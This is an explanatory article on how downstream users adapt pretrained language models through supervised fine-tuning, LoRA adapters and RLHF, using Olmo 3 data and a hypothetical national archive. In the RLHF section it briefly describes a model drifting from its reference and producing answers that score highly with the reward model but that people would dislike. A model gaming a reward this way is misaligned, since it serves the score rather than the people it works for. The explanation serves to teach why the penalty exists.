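# Fine-tuning, RLHF and LoRA: how much control downstream users have over a pretrained model

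## What is trained when, and what control over a model means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building one from scratch takes trillions of words of text and hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, so few organisations do it. Most others who want their own model start from a finished one and train it further. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes several forms. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example questions with the desired answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's rankings of answers to train the model towards the kind they prefer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it.

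All of these methods cost far less than building a model, and they start from a model that someone else built. The organisation that built it is the upstream developer, and whoever adapts it is a downstream user. The question is how much control the downstream user gets over the upstream developer's model.

### Tokens, weights and prediction

A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, using rules the developer sets before training starts. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through layers that combine information from different places in the text, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The layers do this with stored numbers called weights, and a model "of 8 billion parameters" has 8 billion of them.

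Training sets the weights. Given the first four words of "The archive reopened in May", the model assigns "May" some probability *p*, and its error, called the loss, is −log *p*. The loss is about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5. The training program works out which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. Any grammar or history the weights hold after this first stage, called pretraining, is there because it helped to predict text, since nobody writes grammar rules or dates into the model by hand.

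Fine-tuning uses the same training procedure as pretraining, but on different text or with a different score in place of the loss. It only adjusts the model's weights and cannot access facts or opinions separately, because the model contains no list of either.

### The order of training

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Olmo 3 family, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, is an exception: the data, the code and the intermediate versions are all public, and the European Open Source AI Index rates its data sheets as well documented. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models of 7 and 32 billion weights. These are the amounts behind the smaller one, in the version that answers directly without first writing out its reasoning:

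| Stage | Material | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The best of that text, plus maths, code and question-answering data | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning, first round | Worked answers with the reasoning written out | 45.4 billion tokens |
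| Supervised fine-tuning, second round | 2.15 million prompts with direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one better and one worse | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or another model can score | 171,950 prompts |

The first three stages all use next-token prediction and produce the base model. A base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer it or add five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Everything after the base model is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction loss but applies it to example answers. Preference training shifts probability from the worse answer of a pair to the better one. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates its own answers and a checker scores them. For a maths problem, the checker can be a program that compares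 the result with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The rankings for Olmo 3 came from machines rather than people, so the word "preference" can mislead. In many pairs, one answer counted as "better" because a 32-billion-weight model wrote it, while a model about a fiftieth of that size wrote the "worse" one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

Post-training used far less text than pretraining, but the gap in time was much smaller. The second round of supervised fine-tuning used about one token for every 1,700 in pretraining. The 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. Post-training took that long partly because the team ran each stage several times to find settings that worked. The team then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on 224 chips,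 to make an improved version. For the previous generation, Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* puts pretraining and midtraining together at over 90% of the training budget.

The line between base model and post-training is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning examples in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. Anyone who downloads a base model trained this way already gets part of the developer's idea of a good answer.

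The later stages also affect some abilities more than others. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the finished 7-billion-weight model, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.1 to 87.3. Over the same period, the score on PopQA, a test of little-known facts, rose from 16.5 to 20.7, then fell to 14.1.

Customers adapt a model last, and their step is usually the smallest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well, and notes that LoRA typically trains an addition less than 1% the size of the model.

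### What a downstream user inherits

From here on, a model's "foundations" are everything already in place when the downstream user begins. They include the architecture and the tokenizer. The architecture fixes the number and width of the layers (32 layers, each working on lists of 4,096 numbers, in the smaller Olmo 3) and helps determine how much text the model can take in at once (about 65,000 tokens). For Olmo 3, Ai2 reused its previous generation's tokenizer, which derives from one of OpenAI's. A tokenizer fitted mainly to English tends to split other languages into more and smaller pieces, so the same text takes up more room and takes more computation to process.

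A model's knowledge depends on what its developer collected and what it discarded. The web text for Olmo 3 comes from crawls between 2013 and the end of 2024. The first filters cut it from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One of the first filters kept only pages that a classifier labeled as English, so a page in Estonian about an Estonian parish register had little chance of getting through.

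Abilities, such as translating or writing code, come from the same text and depend on the same choices. When Ai2's team gave extra weight to science, maths and code, scores in those areas rose while general knowledge scores fell slightly. These abilities rely on internal representations, which are patterns of numbers inside the layers that encode, say, that a passage is a legal letter or that a name belongs to a river. Downstream users never see these patterns directly, but fine-tuning has to change the model's behaviour through them.

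Tendencies are harder to list. They include how readily a model refuses, how long its answers are, its political assumptions, and what it calls itself. Much of the example material for Olmo 3 came from other companies' models, and the team found that it took substantial work on the data to make the model identify itself correctly. Many tendencies set upstream come from post-training, and a downstream user may have no access to a version of the model from before that stage. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a competing model from Alibaba, has no published base model. Anyone who adapts it builds on Alibaba's fine-tuning as well as its pretraining.

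The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects the format of their output. If that is right, downstream users choose among abilities the model already has and add little to them. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training, which would be unexpected if the model already had the ability.

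### Three kinds of downstream user

The first kind of user is a customer who fine-tunes through a company's service. The customer uploads examples, picks from a few settings, and gets access to a private version of the model that runs on the company's machines, but never receives the weights. The company decides which methods are on offer and which data it accepts, and it can close the service.

An adopter of open weights downloads the model itself. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes. The adopter can train it by any method their hardware allows, including full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Open weights seldom come with the training data, though, so the adopter can change the model without being able to check what data the upstream developer trained it on.

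The third kind is a firm that continues training at large scale, with billions of tokens of its own. The best measured guide to what this can do is Olmo 3's own midtraining, which used less than 2% as much text as pretraining but raised the 7-billion-weight model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, such a run takes about 26 hours on 128 chips and costs roughly $6,500 at their assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

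That startlingly low price excludes staff, failed attempts and the long series of trial runs that settled the data mix. Some of the maths data also consisted of new problems generated from existing MATH problems, and MATH is one of the tests in the combined score, so part of the gain is probably closer to test preparation than to general improvement. Still, evidence about users with a thousand examples does not carry over to users with 100 billion well-chosen tokens, or vice versa.

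### Control in four parts

A user's control over a model is too broad to assess as a whole, so it helps to divide it into reach, precision, durability and independence. Reach is which properties of a model a user can change at all. Precision is whether only the intended properties change. Durability is whether a change survives further training and unfamiliar inputs, and independence is whether it survives decisions by the upstream developer. A test score taken right after fine-tuning measures reach but gives very little information about the other three.

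Training can easily change the intended behavior (reach) without leaving other behavior intact (precision). When Ai2's team extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges general chat answers, fell by five points. Most other scores barely moved, so the training still had some precision. In a smaller experiment, the team trained a model on instruction-following alone, and its chat answers again got worse as it got better at obeying constraints. Mixing in other kinds of data prevented the decline.

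Control over a model can be precise but lack reach. For example, a law firm could use a few hundred examples to train a model to end every client letter with a set disclaimer, and the model would add it only to those letters. But the firm would fail if it tried to train the model to write competent Maltese with the same number of examples.

A downstream user can also have either durability or independence without the other. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a hosted model to write in plain language, and the change persists under unusual questions and through a second round of training. If the provider then retires the underlying model, the insurer loses its version too. A hospital that keeps downloaded weights on its own server can't lose its model this way, but if it trains the model not to give dosage advice, a later round of training on new admission forms can bring the advice back. This return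 of earlier behaviour is called reversion.

Having a copy of the model file does not make a user fully independent of the developer either, because the licence can restrict how the model and its output are used. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a set of maths texts that someone had rewritten with Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's licence would have required any model trained on those texts to have "Llama" in its name, so they had the texts rewritten with a different model.

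### A test case: the archive

In an invented example, a national archive in a small country downloads an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters to help answer readers' enquiries. The developer, a foreign company, has published the weights but not the training data. The archive has one server, a few thousand past replies by its staff, a catalogue, and a large collection of digitised newspapers in the national language. The archive wants four things from the model.

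The archive wants answers in its house style, which is brief, formal and always includes the shelf mark. It also wants better work in its own language, which the model handles clumsily and the tokenizer splits into fragments. It wants the model to learn facts about its collection, such as what the boxes contain, who deposited them, and which attributions the staff have corrected since the catalogue went online. The model also describes a border war of the last century in the terms that the developer's government favours, and the archive wants that slant removed.

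The house style request concerns the form of an answer. The language request is limited by the tokenizer and by what pretraining included. The staff's replies are probably far too few to make up for what is missing, though the newspapers might help. The collection facts are mostly new to the model, and some contradict what it has already learned.

The model's slant on the war is harder for the archive to deal with. Ettinger and colleagues faced a similar problem when they assembled reasoning examples written by other models, and they filtered out those that reflected Chinese political values. They could do this because they had the examples before training began, whereas the archive has only the trained weights. It can train the model to describe the war differently when a reader asks about it, but it would have to test whether the old account resurfaces in answers to a question about refugees,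 or after next year's training on the newspapers.

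## How LoRA adapters change a model's weights

The archive has only one server, which probably rules out full fine-tuning. Training a weight takes several times as much memory as storing it, because the training program also keeps the weight's latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes per billion weights, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model. LoRA avoids most of this memory use because it trains only the adapter, a small set of added weights. According to the same survey, LoRA has become the standard way to fine-tune large models.

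An adapter is much smaller than the model, but its size alone doesn't determine how much it can change the model, and therefore how much control it gives its user. That also depends on how the adapter's parameters change the model's weights.

### The formula

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each layer the model holds a token as a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W*₀ to get a new list. Full fine-tuning can add any matrix of the same shape to *W*₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, allowed only additions that are the product of two thin matrices:

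*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The user picks *r*, the rank. *A* reduces *x* from *k* numbers to *r*, and *B* expands those to *d* numbers, which the layer adds to its usual output. At rank 16, the adapter's entire contribution to a layer's output passes through 16 numbers. The constant α scales this contribution. Dividing α by *r* keeps the adapter's effect early in training about the same at every rank, so the user doesn't need to search for new training settings when changing the rank.

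Rank 1 is the simplest case. If *B* is the column (2, 0, 1) and *A* is the row (1, 3, 0), their product is a matrix with the rows (2, 6, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The six numbers in *B* and *A* determine all nine entries, and every row is a multiple of *A*. A rank-16 adapter is the sum of 16 such products, which allows more variety but still far less than setting every entry independently.

Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Their product is zero, so the adapted model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the original. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the update to each one involves multiplying by the other.

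For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter trains 4,096 × 16 in *B* and 16 × 4,096 in *A*, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% as many. The share grows in proportion to the rank. For Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives about 3 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, the latter equal to nearly 9% of the model's parameter count.

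LoRA also needs less arithmetic than full fine-tuning. For an *N* by *N* matrix, a full fine-tuning step takes about *N*² multiplications to compute the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and *N*² to compute the matrix's own correction. LoRA freezes the matrix, so it skips the last calculation, and the adapter adds only 6*Nr* multiplications. With *N* at 4,096 and *r* at 16, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. This doesn't always make training faster. Hu and colleagues measured a speed-up on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model, but Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that standard LoRA software tended to run slower than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

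### Which parts stay frozen

The user also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention part of each layer, which moves information between positions in the text. Users now commonly adapt seven matrices per layer, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward matrices seem to matter most. When Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of nearly equal size, feed-forward adapters did clearly better than attention adapters, and adapting both parts did not improve results further.

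A usual LoRA setup changes only those seven matrices, leaving the embeddings, the output layer and the small normalisation weights as they were. The embeddings give each token its first list of numbers, the output layer turns the last list into probabilities, and the normalisation weights keep the numbers within a workable range. In the archive's case, a fragment of a word in the national language still enters the model with the numbers the developer gave it. The adapter can change how later layers use those numbers, but the numbers themselves stay as poor as they were unless the archive uses extra memory to train the embeddings too.

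### Merging and detaching

After training, the user can keep the adapter in its own file. The software then computes the original output and the adapter's contribution separately and adds them. The user can also merge the adapter into the model by calculating *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA* once and storing the result in place of *W*₀. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original because it has the same shape.

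Detaching an unmerged adapter restores the original model exactly, because training did not change *W*₀. To undo a merge, the user has to subtract (α/*r*)*BA* from the merged weights. In theory this recovers *W*₀ exactly, but when numbers are stored at two bytes each, rounding can leave small errors, so it is safer to keep a copy of the original.

*Tina* (2025) describes small models whose additional reasoning training sits in a detachable adapter, so a user can switch it on or off without storing a second model. Adapters also take up little space. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and a rank-4 adapter 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

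But other people can detach the adapter too. If the archive gave a partner library the base model with a separate adapter that corrects the account of the border war, the library could leave the adapter out and get the old account back. The adapter also depends on the particular weights it adjusts. If the developer replaces the model with a new one, the old adapter may not fit, and if it does, its effect will be more or less arbitrary.

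### Where the idea came from

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta had already shown in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that fine-tuning can work with very few trainable values. They trained just 200 values for RoBERTa, an early language model, and used a fixed random projection to spread them across all of the model's weights. This achieved 90% of full fine-tuning's score on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The number of trainable values a task needs is called its intrinsic dimension, and they found that it tended to be lower for larger models.

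Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the change fine-tuning makes to each matrix might have a low rank. On GPT-3, where the full rank can be as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Across eight language-understanding tasks, the smaller version of RoBERTa averaged 87.2 when LoRA trained 300,000 parameters, compared with a published average of 86.4 for full fine-tuning, which trains all 125 million. But most of these tasks only involve sorting sentences into a few categories, which is easy for current models, so the scores are weak evidence that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on harder tasks.

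### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues tested harder tasks by training Llama 2 7B on either code or maths. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, as a firm with a large corpus of its own might. For instruction fine-tuning, they used 73 or 103 million tokens of questions and answers, which is closer to what the archive has. The target score below is the percentage of programming or school maths problems solved, and the general score is an average over three tests of common sense and basic science.

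| Training | Target, LoRA | Target, full | General, LoRA | General, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, raw text | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Maths, raw text | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Maths, questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the general score of 50.9, which is for rank 64. The target scores are each method's best, and the general scores sometimes come from a different point in training, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model.

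LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning when trained on raw text. After 20 billion tokens of code, it had reached about the level that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. It caught up when trained on questions and answers, but for code this took an unusually high rank. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7. LoRA also preserved more general ability after training on code, though hardly any more after maths. Some of this difference is expected, since a model that learns less usually forgets less. But the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning on the code questions and still forgot less.

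Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes that full fine-tuning makes. In continued pretraining on code, accounting for 90% of the variation in the change required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, even at the earliest checkpoint. This may explain why LoRA fell behind on code, but it doesn't prove that the task needs such a high rank. Adding faint random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern, so some of the measured rank may not help with the task. The researchers also note that a good low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it, and that the result might differ for instruction fine-tuning, which they didn't test.

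### When an adapter runs out of capacity

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tried to find when LoRA starts to perform worse than full fine-tuning. The company wants fine-tuning to become widely accessible, so it has an interest in the result. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately in every condition. On instruction-following and reasoning data, the loss of high-rank adapters fell as fast as that of full fine-tuning. The loss of low-rank adapters fell at the same rate at first and then more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

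To match full fine-tuning, LoRA adapters had to cover the feed-forward matrices and have enough trainable parameters for the dataset. They also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. In some settings, large batches reduced their performance more than that of full fine-tuning, regardless of rank.

A dataset's token count gives a rough estimate of how much adapter capacity it might need. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and it estimates that memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. If the archive has 3,000 staff replies of 300 tokens each, memorising them would take at most about 900,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model could hold about 6 million. If the newspapers come to a billion tokens, they could require a billion bits, but a rank-16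 adapter on the same model could hold only about 90 million.

This estimate probably overstates the problem, because the model doesn't need to memorise every sentence to get better at the language. On the other hand, text in a language the model handles badly contains more than one bit of surprise per token. Thinking Machines Lab says it is an open question how much capacity useful learning requires. Even so, a small adapter looks adequate for the replies but may be too small for the newspapers. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for customers, saw the limit on a smaller scale when it trained models to write up clinical conversations. At 30,000 examples, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 did worse than full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above kept up with it.

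The amount of data can't be the only factor, though. In the experiments on Llama 2 7B, the maths questions contained more tokens than the code questions, yet rank 64 was nearly enough for maths, while code needed rank 256. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English maths problems are closer to the model's pretraining data. If so, the capacity an adapter needs depends partly on the data the upstream developer used for pretraining.

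Results also depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two 400-million-weight models to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, with up to 15 repeats of each setup. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by two to three percentage points when the models trained on the label alone. For one of the two models, they then used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates, and the gap closed. They also describe the opposite mistake in earlier work, in which reports that small adapters matched full fine-tuning didn't hold up under a stricter comparison. So a two-point difference in either direction is weak evidence when a study ran each method only once.

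### Intruder dimensions

Two fine-tuned models can score equally well on a task even though training changed their weights in different ways. Researchers compare these changes using singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into separate operations. Each operation picks out a direction in the input, maps it to a direction in the output and multiplies it by a strength. These directions are called singular vectors.

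Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of several models before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest ones, while LoRA added new, strong ones that resembled none of the originals. They called these new vectors intruder dimensions, defined as singular vectors of the trained matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Adapters on Llama 2 7B had intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors at ranks up to 256, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

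Models with more intruder dimensions had also forgotten more of what they learned in pretraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama 2 7B. To test whether the intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, cutting the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength reduced maths accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting, and it shows that much of their strength contributes almost nothing to the task.

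The damage depends on settings that a user could easily overlook. Adapters with α fixed at 8 reached the same task accuracy as those with α set to twice the rank, but they had more intruder dimensions and caused more forgetting. At high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA substantially lowered scores on tasks other than the new one. A penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about four percentage points, but stronger penalties also slowed learning.

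Repeated training makes the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. Each task added its own intruders, and the model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The lowest ranks did worst. RoBERTa is small and old, so the effect may not be the same size in an 8-billion-weight model. But if the archive merged a new adapter every year, LoRA might not keep its advantage of forgetting less than full fine-tuning. Keeping the adapters separate would stop the intruders from building up.

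### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of an example answer. Reinforcement learning for maths commonly uses only a checker's score as feedback. Training makes the whole answer more likely if it scores above the average for that problem, and less likely if it scores below. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this feedback provides very little information, however long the answer is.

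The update after one answer has the form *G* = *S* × *a*, where *S* is the change in weights that would make this answer more likely and *a* is the answer's score minus the average. Calculating *S* requires no information about what the checker rewards, so only *a* provides that information. The amount in the update therefore can't exceed the entropy of *a*, a measure of how unpredictable *a* is. If the checker only marks answers right or wrong, this limit is roughly one bit per answer.

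In one of the company's experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 competition problems, which gives at most about 320,000 bits of information to learn from. A rank-1 adapter on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 3 million numbers, so it should have more than enough capacity. It reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment. The argument covers only methods that reduce each answer to a single score, and it gives only an upper limit. The actual amount can be zero, because every score equals the average if the model never gets a problem right.

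Even a rank-1 adapter trains thousands of numbers per matrix. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) designed a much smaller adapter, TinyLoRA. It remixes the two strongest directions in each weight matrix using fixed random matrices. Training changes only how much of each random matrix is used, and all the layers can share the same few values. Training 13 of these values (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 values, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 values and 84% with 120.

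The size of the 15-point gain depends on the baseline. Another table in the paper gives the same model a score of 88.2% on the same test before fine-tuning, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. Against that baseline, training 13 values adds less than four points. The paper doesn't explain why the two baselines differ, but a model's score on such tests can depend on the prompt and on how the grader reads the answer. Part of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected way.

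The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 values raised the average score across six maths tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2. Training 196 values raised it to 53.2. The starting and full fine-tuning scores again come from the earlier work, so this comparison isn't perfectly controlled either.

The information argument gives no reason to expect so few values to be enough. Training on GSM8K involved up to 90,000 scored answers, or about 90,000 bits, but 13 two-byte values can store only 208 bits, so nearly all of the signal must have been redundant. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many values as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have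 seen similar problems in pretraining. All of these tests are in maths, so they don't show that 13 values could teach a model much about other subjects, such as a border war.

### The argument from small updates

The argument that a small adapter gives its user little control has four steps:

1. An adapter trains only about 1% as many numbers as the model contains.
2. It therefore changes the model's weights only slightly.
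3. A slight change in the weights produces a slight change in behaviour.
4. A user who can change behaviour only slightly has little control.

The count is roughly right for common ranks, although it reaches nearly 9% at rank 256. But training few numbers can still change the weights a lot. The product *BA* has as many entries as the original matrix, so a rank-16 adapter can alter all 16.8 million of them. The rank limits how varied the change is but not how large, since multiplying *B* by ten makes the change ten times larger without adding any trained numbers. Intruder dimensions, for example, can be among the strongest directions in a matrix. Full fine-tuning may leave the strongest directions almost unchanged, even though it trains every weight.

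The size of the change in the weights doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changes, partly because an adapter affects some inputs much more than others. At rank 1, *A* is a single row, and the adapter's contribution depends on how closely the input *x* lines up with it. If *x* is at right angles to the row, the adapter adds nothing. So an adapter could leave the model's responses to most text unchanged but completely change its answers on one topic.

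Another reason is that a small shift can tip a close decision. Suppose a model begins its answer with a refusal 27% of the time. Raising the log-odds of refusing by 2 makes that 73%, and the first words then steer the rest of the answer. Effects can also set in suddenly. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied a simplified mathematical model of attention and found signs of an abrupt switch from remembering to forgetting as the low-rank change or the number of layers grows. Real models may not switch so sharply, though experiments on some showed the trends the theory predicts.

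Conversely, a large change in the weights can have very little effect on task performance. Reducing the strongest intruder dimensions to 30% of their original strength barely affected Llama 2's maths scores.

The last step is wrong because the size of a change in behaviour doesn't measure how much control the user has. If the archive wants a shelf mark at the end of every reply and gets exactly that, behaviour has changed very little, but the archive has full control over that detail. A large change can also be unwanted. The safety classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, were accurate on familiar data but flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts as unsafe when the wording looked dangerous. An 8-billion-weight model working from a prompt alone flagged only 2% to 3% of them.

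Part of the argument holds up, because an adapter can store only so much information. A small one can't hold a billion tokens of newspapers, however much it changes the model's style. But a large improvement from a small adapter doesn't prove that the user has much control either. The 13 values worked as well as they did because of what Alibaba had already trained into Qwen, and a user who started from Llama would have needed about ten times as many.

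## How preference fine-tuning changes a model's answers

An adapter limits how training can change the weights, but the training signal determines what the model is trained to do. Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of the answers a user wants, whereas preference fine-tuning needs only judgements about which of two answers is better, and these are often easier to get. An archivist who would need twenty minutes to write a good reply can probably choose the better of two drafts in a minute.

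RLHF, the older of the two main forms of preference fine-tuning, usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

### From comparisons to a reward model

For each prompt *x*, the model writes two or more answers, and a person picks the better one. This gives a pair of answers, the preferred *y*₁ and the rejected *y*₂.

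The second model, called the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers often build it from a copy of the language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first answer:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

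This equals σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made, so the loss for each pair is −log σ of the gap.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. A comparison therefore can't record that both answers are bad. If an archivist compares two drafts that both give the wrong date for a deed, the choice only trains the reward model to score the less bad draft higher.

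### Maximising reward under a penalty

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy made before this step. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the model being trained writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the model being trained gives more answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

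The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to the ones people compared. If the language model moves far enough away from those, it can produce answers that score highly but that people would dislike. The penalty also helps keep the answers varied.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers written by the model. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare.

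Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. GPT-3 was a base model with no training in following instructions, so this result doesn't show that the smaller model knew more. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT from 85% to 71%. Downstream users today shouldn't expect a similar improvement from fine-tuning, because most available models have already been trained to follow instructions.

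The reward model learned from the choices of contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others', the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on.

InstructGPT also got worse at some things, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these declines. Most downstream users can't copy this fix exactly because they don't have the pretraining data. The archive would have to use other text and hope it was similar enough.

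### What the penalty allows

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

The best possible model gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and divided by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Preference training therefore reweights answers that the reference model could already give. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

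Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the wanted one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The fine-tuned model's odds of giving the wanted answer are then the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). This multiplier is about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

| Wanted answer under the reference model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
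| 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| One in a billion | 7 in a billion | 0.002% |

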